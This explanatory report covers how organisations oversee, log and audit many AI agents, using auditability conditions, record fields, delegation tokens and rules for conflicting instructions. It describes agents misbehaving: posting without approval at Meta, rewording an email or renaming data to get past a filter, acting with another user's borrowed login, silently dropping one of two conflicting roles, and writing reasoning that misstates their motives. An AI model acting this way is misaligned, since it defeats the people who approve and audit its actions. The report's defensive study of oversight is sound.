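# Overseeing many AI agents with many people when every interaction is recorded

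## The problem of many operators, many agents and a record of every interaction

Organisations now run large numbers of AI agents alongside their human staff. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages, editing files or making payments. Software can record every instruction, tool call, approval and message that passes between agents and the people who direct them. These records are an organisation's main evidence of what its agents did and who is responsible for it, but a large deployment produces far more of them than its staff could read.

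*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary example. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed customer data they should not have received. The company has to say what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, and who or what was responsible. The paper argues that in most systems now in use, nobody could answer with confidence, because logs often leave out retries, approvals and handoffs between agents.

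In April 2026, the Singapore food company Bee Cheng Hiang exposed the email addresses of more than 95,000 customers, according to The Straits Times' *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*. It had sent marketing emails in batches of 1,000, with every recipient's address visible to the others in the batch. The emails were sent by a program, not an AI agent. An employee had asked an AI tool to write the program without telling it to hide the addresses, then tested it by checking activity logs without reading the test email. Singapore's data protection commission attributed the breach to human error, noted that nobody had supervised the employee's work, and accepted a formal undertaking from the company. The breach was fairly easy to explain because it involved only one employee and one program.

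An agent's *operator* is the person who gives it instructions or is in charge of its work. A *record* stores who or what acted in one interaction, on whose authority, with what input and with what result. *Human reviewers* examine records after the event or look into flags, which mark records that deserve a closer look. An *AI reviewer* is a model that reads records or proposed actions and flags or blocks some of them.

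*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts with a tool and observes the outcome. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) points out that engineers can inspect the behaviour of an ordinary program before anyone runs it, whereas an agent works out its course of action while it runs. People therefore depend on the record of what an agent did in roughly the way they depend on source code for other software.

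### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Storing records does not make anyone accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a manager, court, regulator or audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considered the possibility of consequences essential because it separates an obligation to account from a voluntary release of information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress.

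Openness alone does not meet this definition, because files can be open to everyone without anyone in particular having to examine them. A firm is in that position if it stores all its agents' interactions but gives nobody the job of asking about them. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished between accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation, and accountability as a mechanism. A firm can design the mechanism, which is an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account.

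For Nian and colleagues, a system has *auditability* when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reach a verdict. They say this requires five conditions. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence. They define "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens does, as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility. Bovens's more demanding definition suits the email case better, because the customer wants more than a correct verdict.

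In that case, auditability depends on whether the records show which customer data the agent read, where the address came from and which rule applied. An investigator who spends a day piecing this together is auditing. Accountability begins when an operator or manager has to explain the result to, say, a privacy officer who can suspend the agent and order the firm to make amends. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) apply Bovens to agents in *When Agents Act Unwatched* and note that a log is not itself such a procedure, though it may be evidence within one.

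The agent fits the role of actor badly. A firm can question it, narrow its permissions or shut it down, but none of this compensates a customer or gives her anyone to complain to. The actor has to be a person or the firm, and finding the right person is hard. Long before AI agents, Bovens described the same difficulty in public bodies, where so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. He called this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its top official, any of its members, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considered this last approach the fairest. It also needs the most evidence, which is the best argument for keeping detailed records. The opposite problem, too many eyes, arises when several forums judge an actor's conduct by different standards. After the email leak, a regulator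 might ask whether the disclosure was lawful, while the operator's manager asks whether the task was sensible.

### The governance interface

A *governance interface* is the set of points where people grant agents authority, see what they do, stop them and later question what happened. It includes screens and buttons as well as permission settings, job descriptions and complaint procedures.

Granting authority comes first because every later step refers back to it. Foster separates capability from authority, since an agent that can send an email is not necessarily authorised to send it in pursuit of every goal. If the firm never decided which data its agent might send to whom, even a perfect record of a leak cannot show that the agent exceeded its authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes records kept without such a decision as observability without governance.

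Seeing can start before the agent acts. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) collects examples of products that display an agent's plan and let the user edit it before execution. For stopping, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for governing robots and other physical agents, sets out five modes of human authority that carry over to office software:

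- a person approves each action before it happens;
- a person approves only the high-risk actions that the system escalates;
- a person can pause or stop the agent at any time;
- a person can take direct control;
- a person inspects the action afterwards.

Approval of every action costs the most attention and inspection afterwards can cost the least, but inspection cannot recall an email.

Builders have documented least how people can question an agent's actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems, looking for each stage of an action, from the permission behind it to an affected person's chance to contest it. They found clear traces of what the agent did in 37 documents, clear points where a person or a policy could halt the agent in 6, a clear way to recover from errors in 2, and a clear route for contesting an action in 1. The sample favoured documents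 rich in technical detail, and firms may have controls that they never publish. Still, the size of the gap suggests that recording is much further developed than the arrangements for using the records.

### From one agent to many people and many agents

When one person oversees one agent, the same person gives the instruction, watches the work and answers for the result. Records mostly help that person remember what happened. Even then, the agent writes faster than the person can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an adult reads, assuming a reading speed of 238 words a minute.

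One person running several agents has to divide their attention. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers who regularly work this way. Eight typically ran three sessions at once, and one described giving small, isolated jobs to 20. Developers failed to notice when agents had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. The researchers then built a dashboard and tested it with 16 developers on short tasks. Throughput rose by 63%, and participants supervised on average one more agent at peak, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. Keeping up with agents seems to be a separate problem from steering them.

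Aviation researchers have met the same limit with drones. In a NASA study, operators who saw mock-up displays for ten vehicles said that monitoring so many would significantly reduce their attention, Aerospace America reported. A NASA working group looked for a workable ratio of operators to aircraft and concluded that the ratio means little by itself, because air traffic, the area being monitored and the operator's exact role also matter, according to Commercial UAV News. For office agents, too, a ratio such as "five agents per person" is a poor guide to whether anyone is in control.

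In one-to-many oversight, each agent has one operator, even if that operator's attention is spread thin. In many-to-many oversight, several people may instruct the same agent and want incompatible things. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that chat interfaces usually have a single "user" role, so developers merge messages from different people into one stream. They tested 26 models with simulated colleagues, in situations such as a chief executive ordering a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when people agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. Confidentiality also declined over long exchanges, with Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. An agent that serves two departments, only one of which is allowed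 to see the customer list, could cause the email leak even if no operator gave a bad instruction.

Agents also instruct other agents. Bovens observed that in a parliamentary system, authority passes down a chain from voters to civil servants and accountability passes back up, so everyone in the middle is held to account and holds others to account. Authority passes easily down a chain of agents, but accountability passes back up only if the records preserve each link. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that people find it hard to monitor or override such chains in real time when agents and their subagents work at superhuman speed.

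An incident at Meta in March 2026 had several of these features. One employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer had an in-house agent analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta's spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee knew it was a bot and should have checked. That defence is accurate but leaves out the unapproved post. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the head of an AI safety company said the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output. Responsibility could fall on the engineer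 who prompted the agent, the employee who acted on its advice, or whoever allowed it to post without being asked.

Adding people to a system of many agents does not ensure oversight. *DelegateEval* (2026) judges oversight by whether the right issue reaches someone with the right authority and expertise at the right time. It also recommends recording which role a person was acting in, since one person may fill several.

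### What fifty people can read

A hypothetical firm uses agents throughout its business and governs all of them itself. This is the simplest of the settings Reid and colleagues analyse. Agents that deal with other companies' agents are harder to control.

| Quantity | Figure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 2,000 | |
| Agents | 10,000 | 5 per operator |
| Records per day | 5,000,000 | 500 per agent, 2,500 per operator |
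| Human reviewers | 50 | 1 for every 200 agents |
| Reading capacity per reviewer | 180 records a day | 6 hours at 2 minutes a record |
| Reading capacity in total | 9,000 records a day | 0.18% of all records |

The number of agents is high but plausible. ITPro's *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* reports that Bill McDermott, chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, predicts 2.5 agents per employee at the average Fortune 500 company within two years. McDermott has a commercial interest in this prediction because ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents.

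Two minutes is a short time to review a record. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single user task, or about 270 words per action. Reading 270 words takes over a minute, which leaves less than a minute to judge the action. A reviewer might need to read the whole task to understand one odd step, which would take 13 minutes.

The firm could not plausibly hire enough people to read every record. It would need almost 28,000 reviewers, about 14 for each operator. If operators read their own agents' records instead, each would have 83 hours of reading a day.

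Recording, by contrast, takes little time. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds when software checked each action before execution and wrote a tamper-evident record of it, in which later changes can be detected. The two minutes a person spends on the same record is about 14,000 times as long. At 8.3 milliseconds per action, each of the firm's agents would lose about four seconds a day. Recording also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that storing and processing a log of every model call and reasoning step would be impractically expensive for a bank. They advise firms to log selectively and to watch high-stakes agents most closely. Their objection concerns how much detail to keep. Human attention would still be scarce, and they too describe reviewers overwhelmed by alerts.

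Governments have begun to accept that people cannot oversee everything agents do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm regulator, states that humans must remain accountable for agents but that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. A firm that accepts both points has to choose which agent activity its people review.

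Before any agent acts, the firm decides what a record contains, how it can be traced to a person and who can alter it, because a reviewer cannot later recover what the software never captured. The firm also decides which actions must wait for approval. If every action did, and each approval took an operator ten seconds, approvals would fill nearly seven hours of every working day, and people who face that many prompts tend to stop reading them.

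The firm then has to decide how to use its 9,000 readings. It can draw records at random or concentrate on risky ones. It can also have AI reviewers read far more records and pass on those they flag, but it then depends on their judgement. It needs a way to search for harms spread over many records that each look harmless. It must also divide the work between 50 specialists and 2,000 operators who know their own agents better. Interviews with public bodies in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) suggest spreading responsibility across the departments that use agents, with some central coordination, because agents produce events too often for a separate governance unit to handle. The firm also has to decide in advance who may see the records, who must be accountable for what they show, and who can order a remedy.

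## What a record must contain

Nian and colleagues derived their five conditions for auditability by working backwards from the verdict an auditor should be able to reach about an agent's action.

### The five conditions

In this notation, the verdict is a tuple, or ordered list, of five parts: V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated rule, r is the person, component or chain responsible, and σ is whatever protects the evidence from alteration. Each part has a matching condition.

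| Condition | Place | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | Share of a run's phases that the record covers; total amount of activity missing |
| Policy checkability | ν | Share of rules an auditor can decide from the record; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
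| Responsibility attribution | r | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | σ | Strength of protection, from none to digital signatures; time needed to verify it |

The measures come in pairs because a log can be complete and still be useless. Software that records every database call but omits the query and the data returned covers 100% of the calls, yet preserves almost nothing an auditor needs. Similarly, a log that covers 90% of a run's phases might lack one step or a thousand. The relevant actions are those a rule might concern, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and handoffs between agents, so the log doesn't have to include every internal state of the model.

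Lifecycle coverage is a separate condition because an auditor can have a full account of each action and still not know how the actions fit together. Nian and colleagues extend the example of the leaked email to show this. A policy check blocked the agent's first version of the email. The agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved it. The log kept only the query of customer records and the final send, so an auditor reading it could not tell whether the agent had reworded the email to get past the check. If the query, blocked attempt, revision, approval and send are counted as five phases of one step each, the log covers 40% of the phases and lacks three steps.

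The conditions depend on one another. If someone can edit the log without being detected, no one can trust what it contains. Auditors can check compliance only for the actions and phases in the log. Assigning responsibility requires separate evidence, since a firm might establish that the email broke a rule without knowing whose instruction led to it.

A firm sets a minimum for each main measure, and a run counts as auditable if it meets them all. Nian and colleagues do not say how high the minimums should be. They have not fully audited a deployed system or formally proved that five conditions are enough. The framework is best read as a careful list of ways an audit can fail.

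### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The framework covers *structural* rules, which software can check from the fields of a record. For example, a rule might require an agent to get a person's approval before using a certain tool. Each check has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide.

Nian and colleagues prove that an auditor can decide whether a rule was followed only if the record preserves every field the rule requires about the relevant steps. If any required field is missing, the rule is undecidable. Logging more events in the same format does not help, because the new entries lack the same field.

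Suppose a firm requires a person to approve any email to an outside recipient before the agent sends it. Checking whether the agent complied requires at least the recipient, the time of sending, the approval, the time of the approval and the version of the text that was approved. The log contains only the recipient and the time of sending. The agent did comply, but the firm cannot show it, because the log would look the same if the agent had sent the email without asking anyone. If a firm with five million records a day left approvals out of its log format, it could not check compliance for any outside email, however many reviewers it hired.

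The paper acknowledges that this is not a deep result. It follows almost directly from the definition of "required", which is slightly too strict for rules with conditions. If only payments above $1,000 need approval, a record of a $50 payment is enough to show compliance, even without an approval field. Still, the proposition gives firms an easy test to run before they deploy an agent. They can list the fields each rule needs and check whether the log format includes them.

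The most important rule in the email case, that the email must not disclose anything its recipient should not see, is harder to check because it depends on what the text means and who the recipient was. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to structural rules and leave such questions open. A person or an AI reviewer has to read the email, so the record must contain its full text.

Blank fields can be ambiguous. An empty approval field may mean that nobody approved the action, or that the software failed to record an approval. The paper suggests marking the start and end of each phase, but treats the ambiguity as an open problem. Firms can reduce the ambiguity by making the software write an explicit value, such as "not required" or "refused", and treating a blank as a fault.

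Investigators can sometimes reconstruct some of the information missing from a log. Nian and colleagues tested a method that plants faint statistical patterns in the text each agent writes. With groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text units to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, accuracy fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The technique can help show which agent wrote a passage, but it cannot recover a missing record of approval.

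### Recording human decisions as events

Technical logs often record human decisions poorly. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording each decision as its own entry, on the same timeline as the technical events. It distinguishes approvals from *risk waivers*, which permit a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose, and from *attestations*, which are formal statements such as "this evaluation is complete". Each entry names the decision's owner and gives the reasons, scope, conditions and supporting documents. The researchers built a small open-source program that lets compliance staff enter decisions without changing the application's code.

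Ojewale and colleagues describe a scenario in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and settings it used, who approved its release and whether anyone made emergency changes. At many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. A shared audit trail would let the bank look it up by the deployment's identifier. The bank would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to find out why the customer received this advice. As Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

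A record should document waivers as carefully as approvals. Suppose a manager had exempted the sales team's agents from the email rule for a month. An auditor who saw the unapproved emails but not the waiver would report violations that never happened. If the waiver had expired a day before the leak, an auditor who knew of the waiver but not its expiry date might excuse a real violation.

Nian and colleagues object that this trail follows a model from training to monitoring but does not cover the retries, handoffs and tool calls within an agent's run. The two proposals complement each other, because the longer trail shows who allowed the agent to send email at all and the record of the run shows who allowed a particular email. A shared deployment identifier can link the two records.

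The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). One of the report's ten principles is auditability, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. The report says developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, and give users a way to inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them should keep their audit trails coherent.

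This principle covers more about users and reasoning than Nian and colleagues' conditions do, but it is harder to test because it gives a firm no way to measure whether its logs are good enough. A separate principle, *legibility*, covers whether people can understand what they have reconstructed. A log might preserve the email's entire history in a form that only an engineer can follow, which would be of little use to the privacy officer judging the case.

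### Fields for one interaction

Combining these proposals, and adding a few fields that the email case shows to be necessary, gives a list for a single interaction.

| Field | Content in the email case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for the record, run and task | A shared number for the query, both drafts and the approval | Which entries belong together? |
| Times and order | When the agent made each attempt and when the email left | Did approval come before sending? |
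| Agent, model and configuration | The agent's name, model version and settings | Would the same setup do this again? |
| Operator and instruction | The employee's name and exact request | What did the person ask for? |
| Authority | The permission to send email, with any waiver | Could the agent properly try this? |
| Delegation chain | Any agents between the employee and the sender | Who passed the task on? |
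| Action with full arguments | Recipient, text and attachments of each draft | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| Data used | Customer records read, with their confidentiality class | Where did the leaked data come from? |
| Rule check | The rule that blocked the first draft, and the reason | Why did the first attempt fail? |
| Link to earlier attempts | A mark that the second draft was a retry | Did the agent work around the block? |
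| Approval decision | Approver's name, role and decision, and the version approved | Who allowed this text? |
| Approval display | A copy of what the screen displayed, and when it appeared | What could the approver have known? |
| Outcome | The mail server's response, and any later correction | Did the action take effect? |
| Integrity data | A hash or signature | Has anyone changed the entry? |

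The record of an approval should include what the approver's screen displayed, which is easy to overlook. If the screen displayed only a one-line summary, "Reply to customer query", and two buttons, the log would name a person as having approved text they never saw. An approver who was shown the whole email, the confidentiality class of the data and the reason for the earlier block is far more responsible for the decision. The record should also include when the request appeared and when the person approved it, because someone who accepted a long email after two seconds probably did not read it.

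Ojewale and colleagues include links to supporting documents in their approval entries, but a link does not prove that the document was on the approver's screen. Bengio and colleagues also cite a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that attackers may show human reviewers harmless-looking summaries. An investigator with a copy of what was on the screen can tell whether the approver was careless or deceived by such a summary.

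The storage needed depends heavily on design. At 10 kilobytes a record, or roughly 1,600 words, five million records a day take up 50 gigabytes. If each record repeated the agent's whole conversation up to that point, at perhaps 400 kilobytes, they would take up 2 terabytes. Storing the conversation once and pointing to it avoids most of the repetition. Ojewale and colleagues suggest something similar for sensitive material, with hashes (short codes computed from the content) and redacted summaries in the shared trail, and the fuller logs under stricter access controls.

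### Whether to store the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to log this reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. But they also cite Anthropic research which found that written reasoning does not always reflect the model's underlying reasoning, and they report that Google DeepMind's work reinforces this finding. An investigator who reads the reasoning as a true account of why the agent acted may therefore fix the wrong problem.

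The agent's written reasoning can still help an investigator decide where to look. If the agent wrote after the block that it would rename the account numbers so that the filter would not recognise them, that is a good reason to compare the two drafts, whatever actually drove the agent. If it wrote instead that it had removed the confidential data, the auditor should still compare the drafts and rely on the result. A firm should avoid rules that an auditor can check only by believing what the agent wrote about itself.

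An agent's reasoning can be long and may repeat customer data that the firm would rather not copy. As a compromise, the firm could store the reasoning in a separate field, labelled as the agent's own account, and delete it early for routine runs but keep it for runs that include a block, a refusal or a high-stakes action. A complaint could then arrive after the reasoning has been deleted. The recipient in the email case complained the next day, but someone harmed by a lending decision might take months to notice.

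### Standards for logging

A firm with agents from several suppliers will struggle to follow one task across those agents if every product names its fields differently. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names and formats for the data that software emits about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI cover agents and are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists additions in each release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including details of tool calls, support for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and entries for document retrieval and workflows. Human approval is not among these additions, so a firm may have to define that entry itself.

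Splitting a log into more entries can make it harder to use. Greptime reports that a format with a separate event for each message produced many small entries in long conversations, and that these were painful to query and connect.

*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they had no official release there and still carried the status "Development". A firm can use them now, but it should expect names to change and store the version of the conventions with each record. Otherwise, a search for last year's approvals may miss those filed under an old name.

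ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 on logging for AI systems in general, describes the typical parts of a log entry: a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the content and a level of severity. Its three categories of trigger for logging are ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Its examples of events include a user's decision to override the system, so an approval would easily count as one too.

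The draft lets each organisation choose which events to log, based on risk, but requires it to explain and justify its criteria. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That is realistic, but it conflicts with Nian and colleagues' proposition, because a firm that discovers in June that it needs a field cannot add it to the records from May. For a new agent, it is safer to log more than seems necessary at first and cut back once the firm knows which fields its investigators use.

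*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, while a related European standard, designed to support the EU's AI Act, was at the earlier enquiry stage. Neither was final. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), makes content from ISO/IEC 24970 part of its own requirements, so changes to the international text could affect what European suppliers have to log.

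### How far existing systems fall short

Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier proposals and frameworks, including tools for monitoring agents and methods for auditing AI, against their five conditions. None met all five, and evidence integrity and lifecycle coverage were the most neglected. Their own example of good practice is Aegis, the checking software that they timed at 8.3 milliseconds per action. It records the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, and distinguishes blocked calls from approved ones. It would have preserved the first attempt in the email case. However, even Aegis reliably captures only the component that made the call and its session, so the chain back to a person may be incomplete.

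In the paper, a scan of the code of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest tier of confidence. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it, which can let an attacker run commands or extract data.

These findings are evidence of insecure code, and the paper presents them only as a proxy for gaps in auditability. It argues that a system with unvalidated inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. That is plausible where an attacker could use the weakness to tamper with the log. But such flaws don't necessarily stop an agent from recording every approval, and secure code doesn't ensure that it records any. The scan did not test whether an auditor could reconstruct a run.

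The choice of projects limits the result further. The projects include Generative Agents, which simulates human behaviour, and MLAgentBench, which tests agents on machine-learning experiments. Neither is much like a company's customer-service system, and commercial products may have audit features that do not appear in public code. The researchers also built the scanner themselves, and its raw counts can be misleading. When they ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings, and an automated filter marked 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those 615 reflected privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions.

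A more direct test would sample real runs and count how many of a firm's actual rules the records would let an auditor judge as followed or broken. Nian and colleagues define this measure but have not yet applied it to a deployed system.

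## Tracing an action to the people responsible

An agent's authority comes from a person and may pass through other agents before it reaches the tool that carries out the action. To trace an action back along this *delegation chain*, an investigator needs a record of every handoff.

### What each hop must record

Suppose a sales manager asks a shared customer agent to send a renewal offer to Harlow, a client. The agent looks up the price and hands the email to a mailing sub-agent, which sends it through the mail server. Authority passes on three times, and each time the record should include who granted it, who received it, what it covered and when it expired.

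| Hop | Recipient | Scope | Expiry | Granted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to agent | Customer agent, run 4127 | Read sales records, email existing clients | End of the day | Sales manager |
| Agent to sub-agent | Mailing sub-agent, run 4128 | Send one email to Harlow | 30 minutes | Customer agent, for the sales manager |
| Sub-agent to tool | Mail server | Send this text to this address | One use | Mailing sub-agent, for the sales manager |

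The "Granted by" entries for the last two hops need to include both the manager's name and the agent's. Without the agent's name, the record would look the same as if the manager had sent the email herself, and without the manager's name, the chain would end at a piece of software.

The scope of permission should narrow each time one agent delegates to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that use cryptography to prevent an agent from passing on more permission than it holds. But a model may choose how much to pass on, so a sub-agent can hold a valid credential broader than its task requires.

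Spending limits need an extra step. If two sub-agents check a shared $1,000 budget at the same moment and each spends $800, both checks pass and the firm overspends by $600. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves the amount before issuing a single-use credential. The protocol checks the agent's authority against the same versioned record the firm uses for its human delegates.

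Revoking a grant is harder when people share an agent. In VERA, a system the survey describes, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent grant remains valid. If the firm revoked the sales manager's grant, the customer agent could keep working for other departments. The firm would also have to revoke any sub-agent permissions that depended on her grant.

### Shared accounts and borrowed credentials

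Software often logs in through a *service account*, which belongs to no single person. If 20 operators have 100 agents that all send email through one service account, the mail server's log shows only that a leaked email came from the group. Shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make attribution difficult, according to an article in Infosecurity Magazine. The problem is widespread, since companies have more than 80 machine identities for every human one, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026).

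Borrowed credentials can do more damage to the record, because the log then names the wrong person. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied this in a simulated set of apps with 99 users. The agents served one user at a time but shared a memory of everyone's past logins. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, a search of this memory returned another user's login, but the agents rarely used those logins.

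The researchers then replaced the user's login for one app with another user's, without saying whose it was. All seven models acted in the other person's account, in 80% to 94% of runs. They changed something in that account in 11% to 43% of runs, depending on the model. In one run, an agent bought earbuds with the other user's saved card and passed all nine of the task's checks. The shop's log would show the card's owner as the buyer.

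Labeling each stored login with its owner's name reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. A wrong name largely restored the misuse, so the name should come from an authenticated source. So et al. treat these labels as a second layer of protection behind access control. Only giving each user a separate memory stopped searches from returning other people's logins.

### Delegation tokens and agent identifiers

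A *token* is a piece of signed data that a service checks before it grants access. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that an agent should carry three:

- a user ID token from a login provider, which identifies the person;
- an agent ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits;
- a delegation token, signed by the person, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long.

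A service that receives these can verify the signatures and check that the grant covers the request, has not expired and is still in force. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which already let people log in to one service through another and give apps limited access to their accounts.

South and colleagues consider plain-language limits such as "don't touch sensitive data" too ambiguous to enforce on their own. They suggest that a model translate the instruction into formal rules, which the person then reviews. When one agent asks another for help, the second agent replies with its own formal version of the limits, such as read-only access to two columns of a payments table. Either the person or the first agent approves this version, and if the agent does, no person has checked the translation.

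The design weakens privacy because a login provider that handles every request can track which services each agent uses. South and colleagues discuss credentials that avoid a central provider, but these would take more work to deploy.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, to link an action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, assigns identifiers to instances, such as one chat session, much as an aircraft has its own identity as well as a model number. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that investigators could use an identifier to act against the agent causing harm, but warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to choose targets.

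A firm needs a session identifier to find a particular run and a lasting identifier to follow an agent across sessions. *AICID* (2026), a prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, assigns a lasting identifier and lists the model version and a linked human operator.

### Work on standards

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that NIST's cybersecurity centre also began a project that year on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents.

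The IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, maintains OAuth. Its 2020 standard for exchanging tokens lets a token name both the person and the party acting for them. The token can also list earlier actors, but only for information, and services may not consider them when deciding access. A draft submitted to the IETF in 2025 would have users consent to a named agent as well as to the app it runs in. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, the industry body behind OpenID Connect, published a white paper on agent identity that recommended agents act visibly on a person's behalf instead of logging in as that person. The paper treated the handling of long delegation chains as unfinished work.

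### What a signed token proves

A valid delegation token proves that someone with a particular key granted a certain permission, but not that this person caused the outcome. Nian and colleagues draw the same distinction and consider the problem of establishing cause largely unsolved for chains of agents. In their example, one agent passes a task to a second, which picks a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log contains only the second agent's call. Signed grants would restore the missing link between the agents but would not show why the second agent chose that add-on.

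Some tokens prove more than others. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction. This is good evidence that the user authorised the purchase, but it doesn't show what led the agent to propose it. To find that out, an investigator needs to know which documents and messages the agent had read. Several agents may also have influenced one another, in which case, Nian and colleagues note, the investigator has to reconstruct a network instead of a single chain.

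### Two operators and one agent

Suppose that at 9:00 a support manager tells the customer agent to hold all email to Harlow while lawyers review a complaint. At 9:40 the sales manager, who doesn't know about the hold, asks for the renewal offer. The agent passes the request to the mailing sub-agent but doesn't mention the hold. At 9:45 the sub-agent sends an offer with a discount "for the recent faults", and Harlow's lawyers treat it as an admission.

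Every token in this chain is valid, and the chain leads to the sales manager. The email would not have gone out without her instruction. But it also would not have gone out if the agent had passed the hold on, or if the hold had removed Harlow from the addresses the agent could write to. An investigator can see this only if the record of the handoff includes the other instructions in force at the time, the text the sub-agent received and the rule for choosing between the instructions.

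The agent may not mention the conflict. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether they could satisfy both roles, but in only 22% when carrying out ordinary tasks. In 45% of task responses, they followed one role and dropped the other. They could also consistently favour one side. When told to act for both buyer and seller, they sided with the buyer in 48% of responses and with the seller in 14%. Both roles came from a single prompt, so the experiment does not show how models treat conflicting instructions from two real people.

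### Rules for conflicting instructions

A firm can choose among at least four rules.

| Rule | Result in the Harlow case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rank | No answer, if the two managers are equals | Seniority may outweigh knowledge of the task |
| Task owner decides | The support manager, if the email counts as part of the complaint | Two tasks can meet in one action |
| Stop and ask | The agent waits until someone chooses | Delay, and agents may not wait |
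| Joint consent | No email until both managers approve it | Either person can block the work |

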